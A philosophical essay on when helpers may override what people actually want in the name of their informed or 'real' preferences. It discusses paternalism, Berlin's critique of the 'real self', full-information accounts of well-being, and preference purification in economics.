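# Overriding what someone wants through a mistaken judgement of their deeper preferences

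## What does it mean to override someone for the sake of what they "really" want?

People who look after others sometimes override what those others want, on the ground that they would want something different if they knew more, felt calmer or had longer to think. For example, a doctor may keep treating a patient who has told her to stop, a government may make workers pay into a pension, and an owner may hold a struggling cat still for an injection. Philosophers discuss most such cases as paternalism. In a narrower form of paternalism, the helper claims to be serving the other party's own deeper wishes. If she is wrong about those wishes, she imposes on someone while believing that she is respecting him.

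An *actual preference* is what a being wants now, as its words, choices or resistance show. An *extrapolated preference* is what it would want under stated better conditions, such as more knowledge or more time to reflect. *Extrapolation* is inferring a being's extrapolated preferences from evidence about it. To *override* someone is to act, for their sake, against their actual preference or without regard to it. Theft isn't overriding in this sense, because the thief doesn't act for the victim's sake.

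### Fred and the two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) gives an example in which one of two boxes contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for that box. The helper knows that the diamond is in box B.

Yudkowsky lists six things the helper could do. She could advise Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, destroy box A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond from box B into box A, or let Fred make his mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time.

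Advising Fred or opening the boxes doesn't override him, because he gains information and can still have box A if he asks for it. Handing him box B clearly overrides him, since he asked for box A. So does using the flamethrower, which leaves him no box A to ask for. Both are overrides even though he doesn't lose the diamond in either case.

The other two are harder to classify. If the helper moves the diamond, Fred gets the box he named and the diamond he hoped to find in it. She hasn't acted against any of his wishes, though she arranged his success without his knowledge. If she lets him take the empty box, she seems to defer to him, since she does exactly what he asked. But she knows he wants the diamond and keeps quiet to teach him something he never asked to learn. By the definition above, this is also an override, because she follows one of his actual preferences (for box A) and disregards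 another (for the diamond).

Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his *decision*, and the sense in which he wants box B his *volition*. He offers several accounts of why handing over box A would not really help. Fred would be disappointed by it and happier with box B. He would predictably look back and wish he had chosen differently. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along. And he would have picked box B had he known the facts. These accounts all give the same answer for Fred, which is part of why the example feels so easy, but they can conflict in other cases. Someone may be glad, ten years on, of a job she would have turned down had she known what it involved. A helper who wants to follow her "real" wish then has to decide whether her later gladness or her informed refusal counts as that wish.

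The example is also easy because the informed Fred is so close to the actual one. Yudkowsky calls the gap between them *distance*. A person would readily agree with a short-distance extrapolation once it was explained. They would need extended education and argument before a medium-distance one seemed obvious, and their present self would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. In his long-distance example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer, and the question is what code he would want an artificial intelligence to run. Fred would need years of study to answer, different possible Freds would write different code, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them. A helper has much weaker grounds for claiming "Fred wants this code" than "Fred wants box B", even though the two sentences have the same grammar.

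### Which interferences are paternalistic

Ben-Moshe (2023), in *Internal and External Paternalism*, works with a definition in three parts, adapted from earlier philosophers. One person acts paternalistically towards another if, by doing or omitting something,

1. she limits his liberty or interferes with his decision-making,
2. against his will, without his consent, or contrary (or with indifference) to his values, preferences or desires,
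3. for his own good.

He counts manipulation, misinformation and withholding information as interference, so paternalism doesn't require physical restraint or laws. The person doesn't have to object either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, an entry by the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, distinguishes acting without someone's consent from acting against it, since the person may not know that anyone is doing anything. Dworkin admits that some cases are unclear, such as whether a wife limits her husband's liberty when she hides her sleeping pills because she fears he may kill himself. It seems similarly unclear whether quietly moving Fred's diamond limits his liberty. Overriding is broader than paternalism because it also covers beings such as the cat, to whom the concepts of liberty and consent apply awkwardly.

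The stock example of a justified interference comes from Mill (1859), in *On Liberty*. An official sees a man about to cross a bridge that is known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says the official may seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, since "he does not desire to fall into the river". But if harm is only a danger and not a certainty, Mill says only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. The official should then warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

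This case is easy only because the official knows the state of the bridge, the man almost certainly wants to stay out of the river, there is no time to ask him, and the interruption delays him by perhaps a minute. If any one of these conditions is missing, people start to disagree.

They disagree, for instance, about what should happen once the man knows about the bridge. *Soft paternalism* permits interference only to establish whether a person is acting voluntarily and knowingly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the man speaks only Japanese, so the official cannot shout a warning and has to hold him back. If he turns out to understand the danger and wants to go on, even to kill himself, the soft paternalist lets him go. A *hard paternalist* thinks the official may, at least sometimes, stop him anyway.

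Many people who call themselves anti-paternalists accept soft paternalism, but how modest it is depends on how high the standard is for a voluntary choice. Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, a review of the philosophical literature, sets out the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's conditions, under which coercion, ignorance of the relevant facts, a disturbed emotional state, mistaken reasoning and lack of careful thought all make a choice less voluntary. Few decisions are free of all of these. The same reasoning can also justify stopping people merely to check on them, and banning an activity outright because many of those who take it up do so without thinking. Begon also worries about who sets the threshold, since officials who already distrust a group of people, or people who make a certain kind of choice, may be too quick to judge their choices involuntary. Some people also value acting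 on impulse, and for them a carefully considered choice is no closer to what they really want than an impulsive one.

Paternalism can also be divided by the kind of mistake it corrects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the two kinds "weak" and "strong", but "means" and "ends" are clearer names, especially as some writers also use "soft" and "hard" for this distinction. A means paternalist corrects mistakes about how to get what one wants, and so thinks it legitimate to make a driver wear a seatbelt if he really prefers safety to convenience. An ends paternalist will also correct the wants themselves, and so would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he cares more about the wind in his hair than about his safety. Dworkin's other example is a person who jumps from a window. If he believes he will float to the ground, he is mistaken about the facts, and a means paternalist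 may hold him back. If he jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, any mistake he has made is about values, and only an ends paternalist may stop him.

Fred is mistaken about the facts. The more contested appeals to what people "really" want don't fit neatly into either category, because the helper claims that the person's present values are mistaken by that person's own standards.

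### Two patients and two standards

Ben-Moshe's distinction is meant for this kind of claim. He asks which standard makes the person's present judgement wrong, and compares two patients.

The first is a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood products on religious grounds. During an operation the physician gives him blood anyway. The physician wants to do him good, and relies on the surrounding society's view that the patient's religious beliefs are mistaken.

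The other is Mr R, a man of forty-two with a wife and three children. A horse throws him during a competition and he lands on his head, shattering his top two vertebrae. The injury paralyses him from the neck down and he will need a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days later, after his doctors have explained all this, he tells his wife that "we should let me go" and asks the staff to disconnect the machine. He has no cognitive impairment and full capacity to decide. But two years earlier, imagining just such an accident, he had told her that she and the children mattered most to him and that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern argues that the hospital should refuse his request. The trauma has distorted him, she thinks, and he is not reasoning from the values he has long lived by. (Ben-Moshe put the case together partly from the life of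 Christopher Reeve and partly from invention. It illustrates a way of reasoning and tells us nothing about how often such reasoning comes out right.)

Both the physician and the intern would set aside a competent patient's refusal for the patient's good. The physician applies an *external* standard, which comes from outside the patient's values. The intern's standard is *internal*, because she measures Mr R's request against judgements he holds, or would hold under suitable conditions. *Internal paternalism* is paternalism that applies an internal standard.

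Ben-Moshe allows two versions of the inner authority. A person's *true self* consists of the fairly stable core values he holds most strongly, and the evidence for it comes mostly from his past, as with Mr R's remark to his wife. His *ideal self* is the person he would be with more imagination or more coherent values, and the evidence for it concerns his future. Mr R might insist on being disconnected immediately and also insist that he most values seeing his son marry next year, or his daughter give birth next month. The intern could then reasonably suspect that his wishes are not yet coherent.

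He thinks that internal paternalism is easier to justify than the external sort, because it protects what the patient himself values instead of bringing in somebody else's values. There is clearly something to this. The intern at least owes Mr R an account of *him*, and facts about him could prove her wrong, while no fact about the Witness would much trouble a physician who thinks his religion false. Still, as Ben-Moshe concedes, a patient may resent unwanted treatment just as much when it comes in the name of his own ideal self. (Much of his answer depends on whether the patient could come to recognise that self's authority by thinking it over.)

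It also takes very little to get from one standard to the other. Ben-Moshe imagines a Jehovah's Witness who says that he most values conforming to God's will, even if he dies for it, but also says that he most values seeing his daughter graduate next spring. Ben-Moshe takes this as some reason to doubt that the man's refusal of blood is fully autonomous. If so, a physician who wanted to give him blood because society thinks his religion false could justify it instead by one remark about a graduation, and call it respect for his ideal self. It isn't obvious that the man is inconsistent. People call several things "the most important thing to me", and a believer can love his daughter and still rank obedience to God higher.

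Ben-Moshe recognises much of the danger. He wants physicians who act on an internal standard to know the patient well or consult someone who does, to deliberate with him at length, and to keep asking whether they are projecting their own values onto him. If Mr R discusses his situation over an extended period and still prefers to die, his doctors should concede that this may be what he really wants. Continuing to insist otherwise may be a mistake or "mere bluff". Ben-Moshe allows that even with these precautions, the risks of internal paternalism may outweigh its benefits.

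### Berlin on the "real" self

The political theorist Isaiah Berlin had described what happens, on a much larger scale, without such precautions. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1958), he criticizes an idea of freedom as self-mastery, on which a person is free when his higher or rational part governs him. Berlin grants that it is possible, and at times justifiable, to coerce people for a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. At most, this implies that they would not resist if they were rational and understood their interests as their ruler does.

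Some rulers and theorists then go further and say that people already aim at the goal, because each person has a "real" self that wills it, even if their everyday self may know little or nothing about that real self. They can even identify the real self with a church, a nation or a state that supposedly wills on behalf of its members. Berlin writes that anyone who believes this is in a position to "ignore the actual wishes of men or societies", and to bully and torture them in the name of their real selves. He calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone actually chooses with what he would choose if he were something he is not.

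Berlin objects to the claim that if coercion is for a person's own good, he has willed it and so is not being coerced, though Berlin does not rule out coercing people for their own good. The claim does practical damage because a ruler who thinks his subjects have already consented sees no need to justify coercing them, and so is less likely to notice when the justification no longer holds. He takes their resistance as a sign of how far their everyday selves have fallen short of their real ones, so no amount of it could show him that he has misjudged them.

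Mill's remark about the bridge comes close to this, since he too says that the man who is seized loses no real liberty. But the man actually wants to stay dry and would say so if asked, whereas Berlin's ruler appeals to a wish that the person he coerces would deny having. Mr R's case falls somewhere between these two, because he once said what the intern attributes to him but now says the opposite. Ben-Moshe avoids the worst of the impersonation by insisting that internal paternalism still limits the patient's liberty and still counts as paternalism. But he also suggests that it can make the patient more autonomous and that the ideal self has the authority to approve the intervention, and Berlin would probably have objected to that.

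The criticism also applies to subtler methods. Later in the lecture, reprinted in *Four Essays on Liberty*, Berlin (1969) follows Kant in holding that to manipulate people towards goals that the reformer sees but they may not is to treat them as objects without wills of their own. He objects to lies told for their benefit on the same grounds. On that view, the helper who secretly moves Fred's diamond acts less well than the one who opens the boxes, even though Fred ends up equally rich.

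### Being correct and being entitled

A claim like "This is what he really wants" raises two separate questions: whether it is true, and whether its being true would give anyone the right to act on it.

Both questions are open in Mr R's case. His earlier remark was about an injury he had only imagined, and he made his later request within days of a real one, when he may not have been calm. It's hard to say which is the better guide to what he would want after a year of living with his condition. Even if the intern somehow knew that he would be glad to be alive in a year, he would still be a competent adult refusing a treatment. To justify keeping the ventilator running, she would also need to argue that what he would come to think should outrank what he says now.

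The two questions are easy to confuse, partly because the same author often gives both kinds of reason for leaving people alone. Dworkin's 1972 paper *Paternalism* finds two types of argument in Mill. The first is the utilitarian argument that interference tends to do more harm than good. The second rests on the value of free choice itself, as when Mill writes that a man's way of laying out his existence is best "because it is his own mode". Dworkin argues that the utilitarian argument supports only a presumption against interfering, not an absolute ban, and that even the argument from free choice allows some paternalism.

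Yudkowsky advises that, in everyday life, a friend should not extrapolate Fred's wishes past the point where Fred would readily agree. If Fred says that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky's reasons are utilitarian: humans extrapolate too unreliably and are too fond of meddling in other people's lives for those people's own good. Both reasons weaken if the extrapolator improves, and Yudkowsky doesn't apply the rule to a superhuman one. The same essay proposes *coherent extrapolated volition*, under which a superintelligent AI would act on what humans would agree in wanting if they knew more and had grown up farther together.

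Someone who objects to overriding people only because helpers guess badly should object less as the guesses improve. Better guesses don't weaken the objection of someone who thinks a refusal is binding because it is the person's own. She can accept everything the intern believes about Mr R and still ask the intern to disconnect the ventilator.

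## Why trust what people would want over what they do want?

### How wants go wrong

People extrapolate one another's wishes all the time, mostly without noticing. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work, gives an example. A friend asks you to bring her orange juice from the refrigerator. There isn't any, but there is lemonade, and you bring her that because you think she would want it if she knew what was in the refrigerator. She would probably find it odd if you brought her nothing because she hadn't asked for lemonade.

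One reason to trust extrapolated preferences is that many actual wants rest on false beliefs. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Getting her wish would do her no good. A person can also fail to want something because he has never come across it. Sobel's example is someone who has no desire to eat pineapple but would love it if he tried it. He may have no false beliefs about pineapple, but he can't imagine the taste.

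Some wants pass overnight. A man whose manager has humiliated him in a meeting writes a resignation letter that he would tear up the next morning. Other wants would last longer. In Arbital's example, someone wants revenge on a rival family, but a long talk about what revenge does to a civilization over time could change his mind. In another Arbital example, a man campaigns to outlaw green shoes and sincerely thinks he does it out of kindness. If he could read a printout of his own emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and would reconsider the campaign.

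Anyone who has asked for advice or slept on a decision has treated their own current wishes as open to correction. So a helper who looks past what someone says may be applying a standard that the person already applies to herself, rather than an outside one. This is the best argument for extrapolating what someone would want, and it explains why "she'd thank me if she knew" sounds so much more respectful than "I know best".

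### From competent judges to A+

Several philosophers have built theories of well-being on this thought. On a *full-information account*, what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she had full information and reasoned well. Sobel traces the idea to Mill, who would also let a warned adult walk onto the unsafe bridge. Under Mill's test of competent judges, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving moral considerations aside, that option does more for her well-being.

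Later in the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick considered identifying the desirable with what a person would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. The emotional part matters because the woman in Sobel's example could memorize the divorce statistics and still not know what an ordinary evening with her husband would feel like five years into the marriage.

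Richard Brandt turned the idea into a procedure. He proposed that "good" should mean "rational to desire", and he counted a desire as rational if a person would have it after what he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that the patient draws on the accepted science of his day, other public evidence, and the principles of logic, and repeatedly and vividly brings to mind every piece of this information that could have a specific effect on his desires. Nobody argues with him about values. Suppose he wants to be a lawyer only because he thinks it would make his father proud, and the evidence shows that his father wouldn't care. His ambition counts as rational if he still has it after dwelling on this fact, but not if it fades.

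Limiting the patient to the science of his day at least makes the procedure possible to attempt. But Loeb (1995), as quoted in gwern's summary of this literature, *Against utilitarianism*, objects that it would make a person's good implausibly relative. A smoker in 1925 could have completed Brandt's procedure and still wanted cigarettes. It would follow that smoking was good for him, and became bad for people like him only when epidemiologists published their results a generation later. It seems more natural to say that smoking was bad for him all along and nobody knew.

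The economist John Harsanyi drew a similar contrast between *manifest* preferences, which an observer can infer from someone's choices, and *true* preferences. A person's true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. The last condition applies to the resignation letter, because the man who wrote it knew the facts but was furious.

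Peter Railton's version separates the person whose good is in question from the person whose wishes settle it. Call the actual person A. A+ is A with full and vivid information about herself and her circumstances, and with no errors of reasoning. Then, in the form that Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, discusses,

*X is good for A if and only if A+, contemplating A's situation, would want A to want X.*

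The formula concerns what A+ wants *for A*, given A's ignorance and weaknesses, because what A+ wants for herself is often useless to A. Suppose A has arrived in a strange city. She needs a map, but A+ already knows every street and has no use for one. A+ might want to spend the afternoon on a hard theorem that A couldn't follow. Or suppose A drinks too much whenever there is whisky in the house. A+ sees where another glass would lead and isn't tempted, so she could safely keep a bottle. But she knows that A couldn't, and she would want A not to buy one.

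Even an adviser of this kind can recommend things that A could never come to want. Shemmer argues that A+ cannot want A to want something that it would be irrational for A to want, and that there must be a particular way for A to acquire the desire rationally. He concludes that what A+ could reasonably want for A depends on what information A+ could reliably convey to her. No explanation that Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer Fred would understand could lead him to want a particular piece of computer code, so on Shemmer's view it is doubtful that Fred's informed self could reasonably want him to want it.

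### Enoch's challenge

On all these accounts, a person's desires make things good for her, rather than detecting a goodness that was already there. Philosophers call such accounts subjective. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked why, if wanting things makes them good, defenders of these accounts appeal to informed desires instead of what people actually want.

Sobel quotes his analogy with a watch. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because it makes the watch a better guide to the time. But if the time were whatever the watch showed, charging the battery couldn't make its reading more correct. Similarly, if A's wants settle what is good for her, it's hard to see how information could improve them. Someone who says that A+ is better placed to see what is good for A seems to admit that it is good for A regardless of what anyone wants.

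Defenders could reply that informed desires give more believable results, since a theory that tells the woman to marry her sweetheart must have gone wrong. Enoch grants that the results are better, but thinks that a theory adjusted to give the results people already accept needs some further reason behind it. Defenders could add that people ordinarily trust their reactions more when they have imagined an option more fully. Enoch answers that people do this because they believe, perhaps without realizing it, in values that exist independently of their reactions. He allows that a philosopher is in a better position to idealize if she openly proposes to revise the ordinary concept of value while keeping as much of it as she can. Sobel remarks that many prominent defenders have offered their accounts as revisions of this kind, which makes the challenge less sweeping than it looks.

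His main reply begins with the example of finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would have her cleanse her palate between samples, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case a trace of toothpaste spoils whichever comes first. The tester can do all this double-blind, with no opinion about which flavour ought to win. These precautions help the taster grasp a fact about what each flavour tastes like to her. Nobody has to believe in a further fact about which flavour is best for her, independent of her liking it.

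Sobel thinks that informing A works the same way. A desire that rests on a mistaken picture of an option is a desire "for the option as it is falsely imagined to be". The woman wants to marry a man who would suit her, and her sweetheart isn't that man. If wanting a thing makes it good, she has to want the thing as it actually is, so the subjectivist's own starting point requires accurate information. He adds that someone who wanted to rig a theory would be unlikely to choose this one, since it is so hard to find out what a highly idealized person would want.

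Sobel also denies that actual desires have a special claim to be the default. Going by actual desires is attractive because it ties a person's good to the person herself, so that nobody can impose an alien good on her. But people don't usually feel that their better-informed desires are alien. They ask locals which restaurants are good, and he says only "a genuinely weird person" would refuse to ask for fear of forming alien desires. People do sometimes feel alienated from desires they actually have, as an addict may hate his craving.

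Sobel's answer seems right about the woman and her sweetheart, though Enoch replied to it in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and Dorsey has argued that both critics and defenders miss that idealization can play very different roles in a subjective theory. But Sobel's answer justifies less than many people want it to. He defends idealization as a way of giving people an accurate picture of their options, and he accepts that it loses its rationale when it doesn't do this. Helpers often appeal to what a calmer, more patient, more generous or more consistent version of the person would want, but having these traits isn't a way of knowing more about an option. Ben-Moshe's intern could use Sobel's argument to justify telling Mr R, the paralysed patient who asks to come off his ventilator, what an ordinary day at home with the machine would be like, but not to justify revising his values.

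### Lives that nobody can compare from the inside

The ice cream test works because tasting one flavour leaves the taster much as she was. She rinses her mouth and starts again. Lives aren't like this, and fifteen years before he answered Enoch, Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had argued that full-information accounts are "unworkable" for reasons of this kind. (He still regarded informed-desire accounts as the most plausible ones available in 2009, and said that his reply to Enoch didn't answer every objection to them.)

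One of his examples is a first kiss. To forecast perfectly, A+ would need to know what each of A's possible first kisses would be like. But once she has experienced a few, she can't experience another as someone who has never kissed anybody. The same problem arises for any life whose character depends on what the person living it doesn't know. A+ can't find out what a sheltered life is like from the inside while she remembers all the unsheltered ones. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel as saying that the limits A+ lacks "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

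In gwern's reconstruction, Sobel considers several ways for A+ to learn about the lives open to A:

- A+ could learn about a life without living it. But some experiences may contain information that nobody can get in any other way.
- She could live the lives one after another and remember them all. But then she brings the earlier lives into the later ones, and doesn't live the later ones as A would.
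- She could forget each life before starting the next. But someone still has to compare them, and the judgements she makes at different points may contradict each other.

A defender of the last method could let A+ weigh these judgements and reach a single verdict, but would then have to say how she should weigh them.

Sobel groups his paper with three others, by Velleman, Loeb and Connie Rosati, that doubt whether A+ could have a perfect forecast of every option. Brandt's requirement that the patient represent the facts vividly raises a smaller version of the problem. Someone deciding whether to have an operation could study a table of outcomes, watch a film of the procedure or spend an afternoon with a former patient. She might learn the same facts each way but end up with quite different feelings about the operation. It isn't obvious which of these is *the* vivid representation of the facts.

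Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asks what sort of person A+ would have to be. Norlin's (1995) review describes her example of a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. A normal person must already be a certain kind of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own from which to prefer one of them. Norlin doesn't think Rosati shows that such an adviser is impossible. He says she can only insist that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems.

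Rosati also argues that even if A+ could exist, A might have no reason to listen to her. Suppose A freely points out her friends' faults. A+ needs empathy to understand how this feels to the friends, and that empathy may well make her want A to stop. But A may have no empathy and not care. Norlin compares A to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to order a chocolate pie. Railton's formula handles the pie example, because an A+ who knows that A hates chocolate would want her to have something else. It helps less with the example of the friends, because what A+ wants for A depends partly on what A+ has come to care about, which now includes the friends.

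Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that A's personal ideals are part of what moves her. If A is unfeeling but wishes she weren't, she has a reason to listen to an empathetic adviser. This is a good answer for people who have the relevant ideal, but it doesn't apply to an A who is content to be unfeeling.

A+ could give A good advice without still being A, since people take good advice from strangers. But a helper who overrides A in the name of A+ claims to act on A's own authority. If informing A replaces most of her character, the helper is applying the standards of somebody else who started out as A, and what she calls internal paternalism has become external. According to gwern, Sobel's earlier paper even raises the possibility that an ideal adviser would find us so pathetic that it wished us dead. Gwern considers this obvious anthropomorphism,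 since a sufficiently capable adviser needn't react as a proud human would. That may be right, but such an adviser would also be less like A, whose particular ways of reacting were the reason for consulting A+.

Others concede that A+ would be imperfect but question whether this matters. According to gwern, Stephen Campbell's thesis on well-being describes an adviser who compares lives in pairs, as people compare ice creams, and produces an accurate but not perfectly precise ranking. Anton Tupa's thesis denies that A+ has to see a life from the inside to assess it, because factual knowledge of the life might be enough. gwern would allow A+ to make mistakes, and thinks most of Sobel's argument then fails. A reader of gwern's summary argues that if Alice spends a day reading a good book and Bob spends it being beaten up by baboons, nobody needs a perfect forecast to say who had the better day.

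These replies work well against the claim that nobody can compare lives at all. They create some difficulty for a philosopher who *defines* what is good for a person as what that person would want if informed, because an adviser can only be mistaken if there is something for her to be mistaken about. A helper choosing between the book and the baboons doesn't have this problem, but few people would dispute her choice anyway.

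### Two orders of learning

A+ might have all the information and still give different answers depending on the order in which she got it. Suppose Ana, who is thirty-five, can either take over her parents' bakery in her hometown or join a research ship and train as a marine biologist. She has never done either job and feels evenly torn. A helper can give her a complete and vivid experience of a year in each life, with her memory intact, and then ask which she prefers.

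If Ana starts with the bakery, she gets up at four, learns the work and discovers what it is like to matter to people who have known her since childhood. When she moves on to the ship, she finds the research interesting. But she ends up wanting the bakery, because she notices that her colleagues on the ship leave every few months and that nobody on board would ask after her father.

If she starts with the ship, she spends months on a question no one has answered and concentrates more completely than she ever has. Then she goes to the bakery. The customers are kind, but by the second month she can predict every conversation and their interest in her life feels like surveillance, so she wants the ship.

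Both versions of Ana have had the same two years and know the same things about them, and neither believes anything false. Nobody has lied to her, drugged her or hurried her, and neither order is more sensible than the other. They differ because the first year changes what she looks for in the second.

For example, suppose Ana cares about belonging and discovery, and gives each a weight of 1. The bakery offers 6 units of belonging and 2 of discovery, and the ship offers 2 of belonging and 6 of discovery, so each scores 8 and she is torn. Whichever life she experiences first doubles the weight she gives to what it mostly offers. The second life raises the other weight only by half, because by then she judges it by standards she picked up from the first.

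| Order | Weight on belonging | Weight on discovery | Score for the bakery | Score for the ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery first | 2 | 1.5 | 15 | 13 |
| Ship first | 1.5 | 2 | 13 | 15 |

A helper might try to remove the effect of order. She could have Ana alternate weekly between the two lives, but Ana would still have to start with one of them, and a year of weekly changes isn't much like either life. She could also give two copies of Ana the lives in opposite orders and let the copies debate the choice, but the result might then depend on which copy argued better or spoke first. The ice cream tester also varies the order, but she can expect the effect of one sample to wear off before the next.

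If a helper overrides Ana, Ana's gratitude afterwards is weak evidence that the helper knew what she really wanted. Whether the helper forces her into the bakery or onto the ship, Ana will live that life first and will probably be glad of it, so she will agree that the helper was right. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes the opposite pattern, in which you know that you will prefer to be unmarried if you marry, and married if you don't. A helper who chose for you would get a complaint either way, so the complaint would also be weak evidence of what you wanted beforehand.

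None of this shows how common such people are, since both Ana's evenly torn preferences and the rule that changes her weights are made up. But people's values could plausibly depend on which friends, books and jobs they came across first, and more information might not undo this.

### Who decides how to inform someone?

It would help if one way of informing Ana were the right one, but even people otherwise drawn to full-information accounts have worried about what could make it right. A grocer choosing between two scales can put a known weight on each and keep the accurate one. Nobody can test ways of informing Ana like this if the informed Ana's verdict is what *makes* a life good for her, because there is then no independent answer to check the verdict against. This is the same problem as in Enoch's watch example, except that it now arises after the subjectivist has decided to idealize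 and has to say how.

Ana can't learn from the facts how much belonging is worth compared with discovery, so the suggestion to give her all the facts and nothing else may not settle what she would want. She was torn between the two when she knew little and could remain just as torn once she knows everything. It is also unclear which experiences count as information. Suppose a year on a silent retreat reliably convinces people that solitude is the best thing in life, without anyone there telling them anything untrue. After the retreat, Ana would say that she finally sees what she had been missing, while her friends might say that the retreat had conditioned her. Arbital's entry excludes arguments that amount to "hacking my brain", and everyone would agree with that, but it is hard to identify those arguments without already having a view about what Ana ought to end up valuing.

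Perhaps Ana's own views about how to make up her mind should settle it. Rosati's proposal, as Sobel describes it, is based on a similar idea. It appeals to the desires people would have under conditions that they themselves find authoritative, at least when they are sober and aware. This has the advantage of keeping the authority with the actual person. But Ana may also be torn about how to decide, trusting her calm judgement on some days and her strong feelings on others. Her views about method may also be mistaken, or at least she may come to think so. If she learned that her favourite way of reflecting would lead her to stop caring about her father, she could reasonably take this as a reason to distrust it.

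Ana can't solve this by using the method she *would* choose if she were better informed, because someone has to inform her first, which brings back the original problem. A method can also win the approval of the person it produces much too easily, as a cult's training tends to do. The Ana who started at the bakery will probably say that you have to know what it is like to be needed before you can judge anything else, and the Ana who started on the ship will have her own reasons for starting there.

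Ana could respond to all this by giving up the idea that some hypothetical version of herself has already settled the matter. She can still consult such versions. It helps to know that one of them is happy in the bakery and another on the ship, and if every version she could imagine hated the ship, she would be foolish to ignore that. But they can only advise her. When they disagree, she has to choose, and her choice partly decides what kind of person she will be.

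That idea is attractive to someone making up her own mind, but it is a problem for a helper who wants to decide for her. If the informed versions of Ana disagree and her own choice resolves the disagreement, then a helper who picks one of them has made the choice for her instead of finding out what she really wants.

### Extrapolating less

Defenders of extrapolation can require less than full information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments count only against accounts on which a person knows *everything* about her options. He thinks Rosati herself might accept an account on which "full information" meant all that the person is capable of knowing, or something like it. She speaks of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the information available.

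This suggests that a helper should correct particular mistakes and leave the rest of the person alone. If Ana doesn't know that the bakery's lease runs out in two years, the helper can tell her, and she will take account of it whichever life she tries first. Shemmer's restriction and Yudkowsky's advice not to extrapolate Fred past the point where he would readily agree also tend to favor limited corrections. A small correction is also easy to check, because the helper can explain the facts to the person and see what they say.

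Partial extrapolation can also mislead, because a little more knowledge doesn't always bring people closer to what they would want with a lot more. Someone who learns that a drug can cause liver failure, but not that this happens to one patient in a million, may refuse a treatment she would have accepted with either no information or complete information. A helper who corrects only some mistakes must choose which ones, and she can steer the result through that choice without lying. The risk is greatest when the helper only imagines what the person would say, because the person can't ask questions.

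A more cautious proposal is to act on an extrapolation only where every reasonable way of informing the person leads to the same answer. However anyone informs Fred about the boxes, he ends up wanting box B. Many of Ana's wishes are like this. It is hard to think of a sensible course of reflection that would leave her wanting to lose the use of her hands. With the invented numbers, if Ana had started out giving belonging a weight of 3 instead of 1, the bakery would win whichever she tried first, by 39 to 21 starting with the bakery and by 31 to 21 starting with the ship. In that simple model, the order matters only if she is fairly evenly balanced to begin with.

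Where the routes disagree, a commenter on gwern's summary suggests treating the two lives as incomparable. He argues that a good definition of baldness needn't give a verdict on every head, and that an account of someone's well-being needn't rank every pair of lives. This seems a sensible thing to say about Ana. It also means that the extrapolation gives no reason to override her, whichever offer she accepts. (Whether the extrapolations of *different* people would agree with one another is a further question, on which coherent extrapolated volition depends.)

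The rule is only as reliable as the list of reasonable routes, which the helper usually draws up. Berlin's ruler could accept the rule and carry on as before by calling any course of reflection that ended in dissent unreasonable. One precaution is to decide which ways of informing someone count before looking at where they lead, much as the ice cream tester doesn't know which flavour she is serving.

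Ben-Moshe's intern could try this with Mr R. She might decide in advance that he should hear, in any order, from people who have lived on ventilators for years, from others who asked to stop, and from his own family. If he would want to live whatever the order, she has good grounds for her claim about his deeper wishes. If whether he would want to live or die depends on which group he meets first, there may be no deeper wish for her to appeal to, and the only clear preference left is the one he has already expressed to the staff.

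## Can true preferences be inferred from what people choose?

A helper can rarely wait for someone to reflect for years on what they want, so she usually has to infer it from what they have already said and done. But people's choices often conflict. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and said at which prices they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money. The median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Already owning the mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but the gap between the valuations doesn't show whether the sellers valued it too much or the choosers too little.

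Economists have traditionally inferred people's preferences from their choices, and measured people's welfare by how far those preferences are satisfied. When a person's choices conflict, there is no single set of preferences to infer.

### Removing the errors

Many behavioural economists try to save the traditional measure by *preference purification*, which means reconstructing the preferences a person would have acted on without errors of reasoning. An economist who purifies someone's preferences

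1. observes what he chooses from the same options in different circumstances,
2. treats conflicts between the choices as signs of error, such as inattention, missing information, miscalculation or weak will,
3. works out what he would have chosen without the error, and
4. uses that preference to measure his welfare.

The result is an extrapolated preference, though economists usually call it a "latent" or "true" one.

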